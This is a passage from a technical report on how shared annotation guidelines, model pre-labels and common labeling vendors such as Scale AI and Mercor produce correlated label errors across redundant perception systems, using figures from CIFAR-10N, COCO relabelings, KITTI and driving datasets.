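The clean set can be small. If σ is 0.5 meters, comparing 100 labels with accurately measured positions gives b to within about 10 centimeters, with 95% confidence. For the timing error, the sample would need to include fast vehicles on both sides of the recording vehicle. Developers can also calculate the displacement from an object's speed if the dataset records when the lidar captured each point, but most of the other driving datasets that Justo Miro and colleagues considered lack the necessary information.

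## Several annotators working from one guideline

Developers can rarely measure the true answer for every training example, so they often have several people label each one and take the most common answer. Voting removes errors only to the extent that annotators make mistakes on different examples, which is the same assumption engineers make about redundant channels. Researchers can test this assumption with CIFAR-10N, a public set of image labels.

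### Three labels for every image

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk assign each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to one of ten classes. The images are only 32 pixels wide. Workers earned three cents per ten images, plus a bonus if they labeled more than the average.

Wei and colleagues count a worker's label as wrong if it differs from the original CIFAR-10 label, which they treat as free of errors. The original labels came from web searches for each class name, and paid students removed images that did not fit. If an original label is wrong and three workers all choose the right class, their labels count as three errors.

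| Label | Wrong |
| --- | --- |
| First worker | 17.23% |
| Second worker | 18.12% |
| Third worker | 17.64% |
| Majority (a random pick if all three differ) | 9.03% |
| At least one of the three | 40.21% |

The overlap in errors takes three steps to calculate:

1. Add the three single rates. The sum is 52.99%, or about 53 wrong labels for every 100 images.
2. Subtract the 40.21% of images that have at least one wrong label. The remaining 12.78 points are wrong labels on images that already had one. (An image with two wrong labels adds one to this count, and an image with three adds two.)
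3. Work out the same figure for independent workers. All three would be right on 0.8277 × 0.8188 × 0.8236 = 55.82% of the images, so at least one would be wrong on 44.18%. The overlap would be 52.99 − 44.18 = 8.81 points.

The actual overlap is about 45% larger than expected under independence. These rates don't show exactly how often two given workers were both wrong, but combined with the majority's error rate, they imply a ρ of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for a pair of workers. That is far below the 0.73 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured for two networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images.

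Voting halved the error rate, from about 18% to 9%. If the workers had made mistakes independently, the majority would have been wrong on about 6% of images, assuming wrong answers were spread evenly over the other nine classes. The rate would have been at most 8.3% even if two mistaken workers always picked the same wrong class.

The low ρ may partly reflect carelessness, because a worker who clicks too fast can get any image wrong, and such slips seldom coincide. Wei and colleagues also published the rates for ten batches of 5,000 images each. In the batch with the fewest errors, about 13% of labels were wrong and the overlap was 9.5 points, compared with 5.1 for independent workers. In another batch, about 20% were wrong and the overlap was 14.1 points, compared with 11.6. The excess was larger in the more accurate batch, and most of the other batches fit this pattern. If carelessness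 is part of the explanation, hiring more careful annotators would reduce the number of errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors would fall on the same images.

(The published figures for the third batch cannot all be right. They include fewer images with three identical labels than images with three correct ones. Without that batch, the overlap is 12.5 points, compared with about 8 for independent workers.)

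### Why annotators make the same mistake

Some images are hard to label. At 32 pixels, a truck can look like a car, and the workers confused these two classes far more often than most others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of difficulty in a language task in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. The odds of a wrong label were about nine times higher for ambiguous items, and error rates varied more between items than between annotators. The factor of nine is partly circular, because the paper used the annotators' own answers to identify the ambiguous items.

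The guideline can also be wrong or fail to cover a case. CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, contains pictures of a man holding a flatfish. The original label is usually "flatfish", but the workers tended to choose "man". An instruction to pick the best class does not settle which to choose when both are in the picture. A wrong rule puts the same bias into every label that follows it, as with the displaced boxes around fast cars.

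Annotators may also share training or background. In trials for the CIFAR-100 labels, workers often confused aquatic mammals with fish, which Wei and colleagues attributed to a lack of biological knowledge. Taking the majority of three labels helped less on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that annotators' first language affected which tweets they labeled as hateful, as did whether two questions appeared together or one after the other. Two teams that use the same labeling software would share this kind of influence from its screen design.

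A second team makes its own careless mistakes, and it can remove errors that come from shared background if its members have a different background, though two vendors may employ some of the same people. It does not correct errors from a wrong rule that both teams follow, and it helps little with hard images. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from statistics, that annotators' errors are independent essentially only when they come from pure mistakes or inattention, not from biases related to the content.

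### Instructions as a common cause

If instructions affect separate workforces in the same way, changing them should change everyone's errors at once. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with four labeling companies and Mechanical Turk. All five outlined surgical instruments in images, using a short text, a longer text, or the longer text with pictures. The longer text alone made almost no difference. Adding pictures reduced severe errors (outlines that missed the instrument completely) at all five providers, by between 14% and 52%. Most of the improvement was on difficult images, so better instructions can make some hard images easier to label.

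The study counted each provider's errors but did not check whether different providers made errors on the same images. It does show that hiring five separate workforces would not have protected a developer from the weakness of the text-only instructions.

Instructions can also narrow what annotators produce. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets for testing language understanding, most of which consist of questions that crowdworkers wrote after reading a few examples. They looked for the most common word pattern in each set of instructions. On average, 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the items that workers then wrote followed that pattern. In Quoref, about 36% of the examples asked for the name of someone or something in similar words, as did nearly 60% of the collected questions.

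Some of these patterns might just be the natural way to ask about the subject. To check, Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing the workers any examples, and the patterns became much rarer.

They then trained models on seven of the datasets. When the smaller models learned only from questions with the pattern, they scored 55.9 out of 100 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the others. The gap was widest for DROP, a dataset of questions that require arithmetic, where the scores were 75.7 and 31.8. Training on all the questions closed the gap for DROP and narrowed the average gap to four points. Larger models were less sensitive. The test questions came from workers who had read the same instructions, so the overall score gives too much weight to questions with the pattern, which the models handle best.

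These are gaps in coverage rather than wrong labels, and they resemble the gaps in driving recordings. Two teams writing questions from the same few examples would leave out many of the same questions, even if they never saw each other's work.

### The same images under other guidelines

A few groups have relabeled well-known image collections under new rules. Ma, Ushiku and Sagara (2022), in *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets*, had the labeling company Baobab redo five object classes in about 80,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and five classes in 5,000 images from Google's Open Images. The number of boxes rose by 44% and 47%. They then trained and tested detectors on the old labels and on the new ones. These are the results for one of them, Faster R-CNN, with scores from 0 to 100:

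| Collection | Boxes, old | Boxes, new | Score, old | Score, new | "Person", old | "Person", new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO | 394,620 | 569,309 | 35.2 | 32.7 | 51.6 | 42.4 |
| Open Images | 16,961 | 24,995 | 38.7 | 46.5 | 17.6 | 45.9 |

The same company annotated both datasets for Ma and colleagues, yet the score for "person" fell sharply on COCO and rose sharply on Open Images. Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to their own guidelines. For COCO, annotators had to box as many people as possible, including visible body parts, reflections and people in photographs, which created many small, difficult targets. For Open Images, they skipped reflections and small body parts and usually stopped at 15 boxes per class.

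The 44% increase in COCO boxes partly reflects changes in the labeling rules, not just objects that the old labels had missed. The original rules allowed one box around a crowd, while the new ones required a box around each person, so the count rose even where every old box was right. The new rules also excluded some things that the old labels had included, such as stools in the class "chair". Some changes did correct errors, such as missing boxes in both datasets and a fox labeled as a dog in Open Images, but the totals don't separate these corrections from changes in definition.

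Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, describe how their company, Sama, relabeled all 123,287 COCO training and validation images. Annotators started from the old outlines, drew tighter ones and split up crowds. Zimmermann and colleagues then treated each set of labels as a detector's output and scored it against the other. Sama's boxes scored 48.3 against the original labels, and the original boxes scored 47.0 against Sama's. A detector that reproduced one guideline perfectly would therefore score below 50 out of 100 under the other.

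Real detectors were affected much less, each scoring a little better on the labeling style it had learned. One trained on the original labels scored 40.3 on them and 39.1 on Sama's, while one trained on Sama's scored 40.9 on those and 38.4 on the originals. Most of the differences between the two sets of labels are apparently too irregular for a detector to learn or are in objects it misses anyway.

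Zimmermann and colleagues say that neither set is better. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024), which introduced another relabeling, treats loose outlines and unlabeled objects in COCO as errors to correct. Whether a loose outline is an error depends on what the labels are for and can't be determined by counting changed labels.

### High agreement on wrong labels

Labeling projects commonly measure quality by agreement between annotators. Low agreement is a bad sign, since two people who give different answers to a question with one right answer cannot both be correct. But high agreement allows high accuracy without guaranteeing it. *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024) proves an upper bound for annotators who tend to be right on the same items. If two of them agree on 90% of items, their average accuracy can be at most about 97%. There is no matching lower bound. If two annotators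 follow a rule that wrongly counts people pushing bicycles as cyclists, they will agree on every such person, and all of those labels will be wrong.

More sophisticated ways of combining labels can have the same weakness. The standard Dawid-Skene model estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights the answers accordingly. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that this model assumes annotators' answers are independent given the true label. If most annotators share a mistake, the model can treat their answer as the true label and rate the one annotator who labels the object correctly as unreliable.

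Expert review may also miss faults in the guideline itself. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023) analyzed 42,611 audited ratings of search results for music, videos and apps. It defined an error as a violation of the guideline, and the auditors were experts who had helped to write that guideline. An audit of this kind, like nuTonomy's review of nuScenes, can find careless annotators but not a bad rule. Annotators who start from the same model's suggestions may also agree more without being more accurate.

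### Three ways to organize the labeling

A developer who needs labels for two channels could hire two teams and give them the same guideline, hire two teams and give each its own guideline, or hire one team and have an expert settle disputed labels. In the second option, different people would write the two guidelines from the same safety requirement, such as that the car must not hit anyone on foot.

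| Source of error | Two teams, one guideline | Two teams, two guidelines | One team with adjudication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slips | Differ between channels | Differ between channels | Fewer, but shared |
| Annotators' background | Differs if the teams do | Differs if the teams do | Shared |
| Wrong or silent rule | Shared | Can differ | Shared, unless the expert overrules it |
| Hard images | Largely shared | Largely shared | Largely shared |

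Two teams working from one guideline produce labels that the developer can compare directly. If both label some of the same images, their disagreements point to mistakes and unclear rules. The cost is modest if each team otherwise labels only its own channel's data. However, the teams need to ask questions separately. Baobab's annotators shared a sheet of questions and answers, which helps consistency but would spread a wrong answer to everyone.

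**Using two guidelines** is the only one of these arrangements that can keep a wrong rule out of one channel. If one guideline counts a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist and the other as a pedestrian, the channels will disagree about that person, and a comparison can reveal the problem. The drawback is that many other disagreements will come from harmless differences between the guidelines. Existing driving datasets suggest how common such differences might be. *ParisLuco3D* (2023) notes that, of nuScenes and SemanticKITTI, one counts bike lanes as road and the other as sidewalk. According to *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025), the single class "vehicle" in Waymo's dataset covers five classes in Cityscapes and nine in nuImages.

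A car that compared two channels trained under different guidelines would need a rule for translating between their classes, and both channels would depend on that rule. Zimmermann and colleagues advise against merging datasets with conflicting styles, because the resulting network may behave unpredictably. The developer also has to write and maintain two guidelines, and the people writing them may still overlook the same thing, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did when they worked separately from one specification. None of the relabeling studies measured how often detectors trained under different guidelines fail together, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

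**Adjudication** is good at removing slips. In CIFAR-10N, excluding the faulty batch, the three workers disagreed on about 37% of the images. If an expert resolved all of these correctly, the only images still wrong would be those with three identical wrong labels, about 0.6% of the total, compared with roughly 9% after a simple vote. That is a large gain for one team, but it takes a lot of expert time, and the expert would never see the errors on which everyone agreed.

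In practice, review may achieve much less. *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from four companies and Mechanical Turk on 57,648 images and found that the companies' internal quality checks improved the labels marginally at best, while better instructions helped substantially. If both channels train on the adjudicated labels, they share every mistake that remains, including the expert's own.

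A developer considering two guidelines could first try them on a few hundred images, with each team labeling some under each guideline. Differences between teams using the same guideline would come from mistakes or the annotators' backgrounds, while differences between one team's labels under the two guidelines would come mostly from the rules. If both guidelines produced the same labels for people pushing bicycles, children and wheelchair users, the second would add little protection for these groups.

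## Labels proposed by a model and approved by people

Developers often have a model label the data first and then pay people to review its suggestions. Suggestions reviewed this way are called pre-labels, while labels that nobody checks one by one are called auto-labels. In both cases, the model's mistakes can become ground truth. If the model overlooks a pedestrian and the reviewer doesn't notice, the pedestrian is unlabeled in the training data of every channel that uses the dataset. A second labeling team offers little protection if both teams start from the same model's suggestions.

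### Annotators who saw a language model's suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how closely reviewers follow a model. They had 410 annotators (350 according to the published abstract) label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The excerpts included 200 from New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic, and 200 from Boston about local problems before a mayoral election. For the New York excerpts, annotators could apply any of 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them applied it.

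A control group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the screen. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels for New York that annotators also applied:

| Annotators who applied the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
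| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 as if the annotators' labels were the ground truth. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model applies wrong labels and when it omits right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions as plain text. Llama 3.1's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' labels were identical in both comparisons. Annotators applied one label, for people who based their decision on data, to 4 excerpts without GPT-4's suggestions and to 19 with them.

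The suggestions may not have made the labels worse. The task has no single right answer, unaided annotators often disagreed, and some suggestions may have pointed out themes that people had missed. Annotators who saw suggestions also passed simple comprehension checks as often as those who didn't. But five people who have seen the same suggestion don't provide five independent opinions, so a majority vote removes fewer of the model's mistakes.

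Annotators who correct a model's labels can agree more because they saw the same suggestions, even if their labels are no more accurate. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), the same people labeled online comments about the housing market in two rounds, first on their own and then by correcting a language model's labels. They agreed much more in the second round, and the mix of labels changed. The model's labels showed no similar change between rounds, which suggests that the comments were not the cause. Practice may explain part of the higher agreement, since the round with suggestions came second.

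Reviewers catch some kinds of mistake far more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, including the errors, but presented them as AI output. Reviewers caught 82% of the mistyped numbers and about 77% of the numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that broke the task's definitions. A pre-labeler that misapplies a rule in the annotation guideline makes this last kind of error every time the rule comes up.

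People who liked AI missed more errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Reviewers rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, when they had to type in the correct value after each rejection. Image labeling could have the same problem, because drawing a missing box takes more effort than approving an image.

### Proposed classes and boxes in images

The influence of a suggestion on image labels varies widely. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues measured it in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) while relabeling four well-known collections. They showed each object to at least 11 annotators, who either confirmed a proposed class or picked another. For 1,000 random objects from each collection, and from each of 11 groups of classes in COCO, other annotators chose a class without seeing a proposal. The proposals came from the people who had first marked the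 objects, but a model's proposals would look much the same to an annotator.

| Objects | Votes for the class, no proposal | With proposal | With proposal, after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO, kitchen items | 73.4% | 90.2% | 80.6% |
| COCO, accessories | 77.2% | 91.4% | 84.5% |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| COCO, vehicles | 81.0% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
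| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

The model's proposal strongly affected how people labeled kitchen items but had no effect in the expected direction on KITTI. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on how ambiguous the objects look and how distinct the classes are.

Their correction removed more than half of the bias for kitchen items and Pascal VOC. For Pascal VOC, it halves the proposed class's share of the votes, then rescales all the shares to total 100%. If 9 of 11 annotators accept a proposal, its share falls from 82% to 69%, which restores some doubt about ambiguous objects. But if all 11 accept a wrong proposal, its share stays at 100%.

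Instructions can also keep reviewers from finding mistakes. Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators the existing boxes for the Cityscapes training images and asked them only to add missing objects, but had them label the validation images from scratch. A comparison with the original labels revealed 21 wrong classes in 2,975 training images and 64 in 500 validation images, about 18 times as many per image. It also revealed about seven times as many badly placed boxes per image in the validation set. Penquitt and colleagues attribute the low counts in the training set to the instruction.

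For the position of boxes, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, tried giving reviewers a hint. They asked 120 people to correct a detector's boxes in KITTI images. Half of them saw the edges of each box colored from blue to red, depending on how unsure the detector was about that edge. The researchers measured the average overlap with boxes that they had redrawn themselves:

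| Boxes | Overlap |
| --- | --- |
| Original KITTI labels | 84.7% |
| Detector, before review | 86.9% |
| After review without colors | 88.3% |
| After review with colors | 89.0% |

Reviewers who saw the colors were also 7% faster. Reviewers who didn't see them tended to adjust boxes that were already well placed and leave the uncertain ones alone. The gain in overlap is small, though. When the analysis accounts for the quality of the detector's boxes, the gain remains statistically significant only on the harder images. The colors also can't help with pedestrians the detector missed, because there is no box to color.

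### Driving datasets labeled by models

Some driving datasets contain tracks of moving objects that nobody labeled by hand. Developers use these datasets to train models that predict what other road users will do or plan the car's path. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with more than 570 hours of driving in six US cities. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues labeled the objects automatically because hand labeling on this scale would have cost too much. At ten frames a second, the dataset has about 20 million frames. Labeling them by hand would cost about €16 million at €0.775 a frame, the lowest price Gottschalk and colleagues considered.

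Waymo's labeling system works in three steps:

1. A detector finds objects in each lidar frame.
2. A tracker links the detections that belong to the same object.
3. Another network refines the object's boxes, using all the frames in which it appears.

This software doesn't have to run in real time, so it can use larger models and later frames. Ettinger and colleagues report that it is more accurate than the perception software in the car, whose output most earlier motion datasets used as ground truth.

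The nuPlan dataset has 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe a labeling system with the same three steps, although the third refines only vehicle boxes. They left out heavy rain and night driving because these would have reduced the quality of the labels, so the labeling model's weaknesses limited what the dataset covers.

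nuPlan also infers the state of traffic lights from how vehicles move. If vehicles are crossing an intersection in the direction that a light controls, the system labels the light green. If they slow down or wait in front of it, the label is red. Under this rule, a car that runs a red light could turn the label green.

Two planning channels trained on nuPlan would share these gaps and guesses. Training one of them on Waymo's dataset instead would give them separate recordings. However, both labeling systems begin with a lidar detector, and an object the detector misses gets no track. If the two detectors miss similar objects, both datasets will lack tracks for those objects.

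Auto-labels based on a single camera are much less accurate because the labeling model has to estimate distance from the image. Many such labeling tools take their distances from depth foundation models, large networks trained to estimate depth in all kinds of scenes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineAny3D*, found that these models are too imprecise for 3D boxes and that the tools inherit their bias. They trained the same detector on three sets of labels for KITTI and tested it against the original labels. The scores run from 0 to 100:

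| Training labels | Easy objects | Moderate | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original KITTI labels | 32.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| Auto-labels | 13.6 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Auto-labels with corrected distances | 15.8 | 14.2 | 11.0 |

To correct the distances, Zhang and colleagues projected each 3D box onto the image and used another model to check whether it fitted the object, since a box at the wrong distance looks too small or too large. This recovered less than a fifth of the loss.

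The test uses the same strict overlap threshold of 0.7 as Wang and colleagues' tests, so a distance error of about 70 centimeters is enough to fail for a 4-meter-long car seen from directly behind. The scores don't show how much of the error is consistent. But two labeling tools from different companies may put the same cars in the wrong place if they use the same depth model.

### Two rounds of pre-labeling

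Suppose a pre-labeler misses 20% of distant pedestrians and reviewers restore half of them, leaving 10% unlabeled. Suppose also that these 10% are of a recognizable kind, such as people partly hidden by parked cars. Two redundant channels train on the reviewed labels and learn to ignore this kind of pedestrian, and each independently misses 5% of the others. Each channel then misses 14.5% of distant pedestrians, and both miss the same 10.2%, compared with 2.1% if all their failures were independent. The failure correlation ρ is about 0.66.

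The developer now trains a second pre-labeler on the reviewed labels and uses it on new recordings. Reviewers again restore half of what it misses. The result depends on what the second pre-labeler has learned:

| Second pre-labeler | Misses | Unlabeled after review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finds every kind of pedestrian that has labels | 10% | 5% |
| Has the same weaknesses as the first | 20% | 10% |
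| Ignores the unlabeled kind and misses 20% of the rest | 28% | 14% |

In the top row, the model learns from the reviewers' corrections and the gap shrinks. But the second review may catch fewer pedestrians than this row assumes, because those the model still misses are the kind that the first reviewers overlooked. If the next reviewers overlook them too, 10% stay unlabeled. In the bottom row, the gap grows, and it would level off at about 17% if the same pattern continued for many rounds.

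If the first reviewers had instead left out pedestrians at random, about 90% of similar pedestrians would have a label, and the second pre-labeler would mostly learn the right pattern.

If the test labels come from the same process, the model in the top row gets a perfect score even though it misses one in ten.

### The case for pre-labels

Pre-labels can be better than labels people produce alone. In Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues' experiment, the detector's boxes were more accurate than KITTI's original labels even before anyone reviewed them. A model also doesn't make mistakes from fatigue or misclicks, and it applies what it has learned in much the same way to every image.

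*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports a particularly favorable result. Students sorted tweets by whether they supported or opposed the government's measures against the pandemic. Those who saw a model's suggestions labeled 91% of the test tweets correctly, compared with 71% for those who did not. Agreement rose from 0.48 to 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

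However, the test tweets came from the 200 that experts had labeled to train the model, and its suggestions were right on 97% of them. On tweets held back from training, the model was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the unaided students. The experiment shows that very good suggestions help, but not whether the students would have rejected bad ones.

The time savings are also uncertain. Penquitt and colleagues' annotators took about twice as long to choose a class without a proposal. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators took longer with suggestions, spending 66 to 79 seconds per New York excerpt with GPT-4 compared with 54 without. However, they also had to answer an extra question about the quality of the suggestions.

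Beck, Eckman and colleagues also cite earlier research in which errors were more systematic when people reviewed pre-labels and more random when they worked alone. Reviewing pre-labels could therefore leave a developer with fewer wrong labels in total but more that cause the same error in both channels.

### Blind samples, separate models and searches for missing objects

A developer can measure a model's influence by having some annotators work blind, without seeing its suggestions. In the example, a blind sample with 400 distant pedestrians would measure the unlabeled 10% to within about 3 percentage points. The annotators need to see whole images without any boxes. Penquitt and colleagues' comparison started from objects that already had a box, which is enough to test the class but can't reveal a missing object. Blind annotators also overlook people, so the true gap may be larger than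 the measured one. The method fails if the annotators consult a model without being asked to, and it corrects only the images in the sample unless the developer uses the results to improve the rest.

A developer could also use a different pre-labeling model for each channel, but this helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's, the F1 was 0.62, higher than either model's score against unaided annotators. The two models apparently interpreted the excerpts similarly to each other and differently from people. Both models are now old, and newer ones may match people better, but a developer would need to check this for their own task.

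Suppose two pre-labelers each miss 20% of distant pedestrians, and half of these misses coincide. If each channel gets labels from its own model and its own reviewers, who again restore half, each channel's labels lack 10% of the pedestrians. Between 2.5% and 5% are missing from both sets, depending on how often the two groups of reviewers overlook the same people. The developer could instead combine both models' suggestions before a single review. Each channel's labels would then lack only 5%, but it would be the same 5%. Combining the suggestions therefore improves each channel's labels but may increase the share of pedestrians missing from both.

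The developer can also have reviewers search for missing objects. If they restored 80% of the missed pedestrians instead of half, the unlabeled share would fall from 10% to 4%. Penquitt and colleagues had three annotators in turn mark every object that the previous ones had missed. Existing boxes and classes still need a separate check, as the Cityscapes training images show. The search is also unlikely to find every missing object. After a review aimed at pedestrians missing from KITTI's labels, described in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), experts checked 200 of the corrected images and still found people without a box.

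A second detector can guide the search by listing objects it finds that the labels lack. Penquitt and colleagues tested this on real label errors, most of which were missing objects. Checking every detection on the list would uncover nearly all the errors, but at most about 2% of the checks would find one. Checking only high-confidence detections would uncover 62% of the errors in KITTI, and 57% of the checks would find one. In Cityscapes, the figures were 44% and 28%. The second detector should have different weaknesses from the pre-labeler, because otherwise it would miss the same pedestrians.

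## Mercor and the concentration of labeling vendors

Two companies can build their systems separately and still buy labels from the same supplier. In spring 2026, a hacking attack on Mercor drew attention to such an overlap among the largest AI developers. Mercor is a San Francisco startup that recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals to write and grade training examples for language models. If a hospital uses one company's model to draft a summary and another's to check it, Mercor's contractors may have helped train both.

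### The attack and Mercor's customers

In late March 2026, a group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The code, which was online only briefly, stole login credentials. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor brought in outside investigators but did not answer Nolan's questions about that claim.

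The AI companies had more to lose than contractors' personal details. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which relied partly on reporting by Wired, the attackers may also have obtained several customers' labeling protocols, training strategies and criteria for selecting data. The customers responded differently:

| Company | Response in April 2026 | Named as a customer in July 2026 |
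| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Paused its work with Mercor and investigated | No |
| OpenAI | Investigated without pausing | Yes |
| Anthropic | Declined to comment | Yes |
| Google | Reportedly assessed the damage | Yes |

A Meta spokesman confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal, where Bindley (2026) also counted at least seven class-action lawsuits against Mercor. In July, the headline of Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) said the breach had cost Mercor Meta's business, and the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026) wrote that Meta had not resumed work. Mercor kept growing without Meta's business, and in November it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, double that of a year earlier.

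This was a security failure and does not suggest that Mercor's contractors labeled anything incorrectly. It is relevant here because one event at one supplier affected several competing developers. A mistake in how Mercor trains its graders could affect the same developers, and it would be harder to notice than a theft that the thieves announce.

### How large one vendor's share is

The Information saw Mercor's financial documents and reported in July 2026 that the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or roughly $560 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models used to build other products. The customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as the newer labs Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

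The 91% figure measures how much Mercor depends on the labs. To measure how much the labs depend on Mercor, one would need to know what share of each lab's training data comes from Mercor, which the financial reports don't give. Revenue is a poor substitute because Mercor's includes the money it passes on to contractors, about two thirds of the total. A competitor that did the same amount of work but counted only its own fee as revenue would look much smaller.

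Scale AI, which labeled nuScenes, was the best-known supplier before Mercor's rise. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had paid Scale and similar companies billions of dollars, according to The Information. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay close to $15 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive went to work for Meta. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, then planned to leave. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* relays the explanation that rival labs feared their plans and methods would leak to Meta.

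Fear of leaks can end customers' shared dependence on a labeling vendor, as it apparently did here, but only as a side effect. Customers who leave to protect their secrets have no particular reason to choose different replacements, and if two of them move to the same vendor, their labels again come from a single source.

Mercor is now seeking customers well beyond the labs. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that labs and other businesses draw on "the same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure". (Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text.) Foody presents this as an advantage, and it may improve quality, since Mercor can apply what it learns from one customer to the next. But if a bank adapts an open model with Mercor's help and uses a lab's model to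 check its answers, both models may depend on Mercor. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company also hopes to sign up Chinese model developers.

### Who labeled the driving datasets

Labeling companies often serve several fields. Drew's *The Startups Taking on Scale AI—In Robotics* reports that many robotics companies have used Scale AI, as has OpenAI, and lists Kognic among its smaller competitors. A developer who trains two driving channels on two public datasets may therefore get both sets of labels from the same company without having hired it.

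| Dataset | Who labeled it | Where the cars drove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes | Scale AI | Boston, Singapore |
| PandaSet | Probably Scale AI | San Francisco, and a road from Palo Alto to San Mateo |
| Lyft Level 5 | An unnamed commercial vendor | Palo Alto |

The entry listing Scale AI as PandaSet's labeling vendor is an inference. Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2021) describe the annotation in *PandaSet* without saying who did it, but one of them worked at Scale AI, and Scale hosts the dataset on its website. If the inference is right, training one channel on nuScenes and the other on PandaSet would give them different recordings but the same labeling vendor.

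The two datasets also have similar rules about which objects get a box. An object needs one lidar or radar point in nuScenes and five lidar points in PandaSet, though PandaSet annotators could also box a hidden or distant object if it had five points in another frame. PandaSet can therefore give a camera channel much the same blind spot as nuScenes for pedestrians the lidar never detects. The similarity may not come from Scale, because customers usually set these rules and the reason for this one is obvious to anyone who labels lidar data.

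### Objects that vendors missed

Kang, a researcher at Stanford, worked with colleagues there and at the Toyota Research Institute on a tool for finding objects that commercial annotators had left out. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, tested it on Lyft Level 5 and on a private driving dataset. "Leading" commercial vendors had labeled both. The tool, called Fixy, compares the vendor's boxes with those of a trained detector:

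1. It groups boxes that overlap at the same moment and links them from frame to frame, so that each object has one track.
2. From existing labels, it learns which sizes and speeds are common. A car moving at 30 miles per hour is likely, and one moving at 300 is not.
3. It looks for tracks that the detector found and the annotators did not, and ranks them by how much they resemble real objects.
4. An expert checks the tracks at the top of the list.

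In the Lyft data, the annotators had missed several cars and a black truck less than 25 meters from the recording vehicle. Fixy found up to 75% of the errors that Kang and colleagues were looking for, and its warnings were correct up to twice as often as those from hand-written rules. The researchers' organization already employed experts to audit vendors' labels but could not afford to have them check everything, so a ranking of likely errors is useful.

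These figures measure how well Fixy finds errors, not how often the vendors make them, and they can't be used to compare the vendors, whom the paper doesn't name. Kang and colleagues also didn't study whether annotators at different companies miss the same objects. Fixy is weakest at finding the errors most dangerous to redundant channels, because it cannot flag a kind of object that its detector has learned to ignore from the same annotators' labels.

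### What two customers of one vendor share

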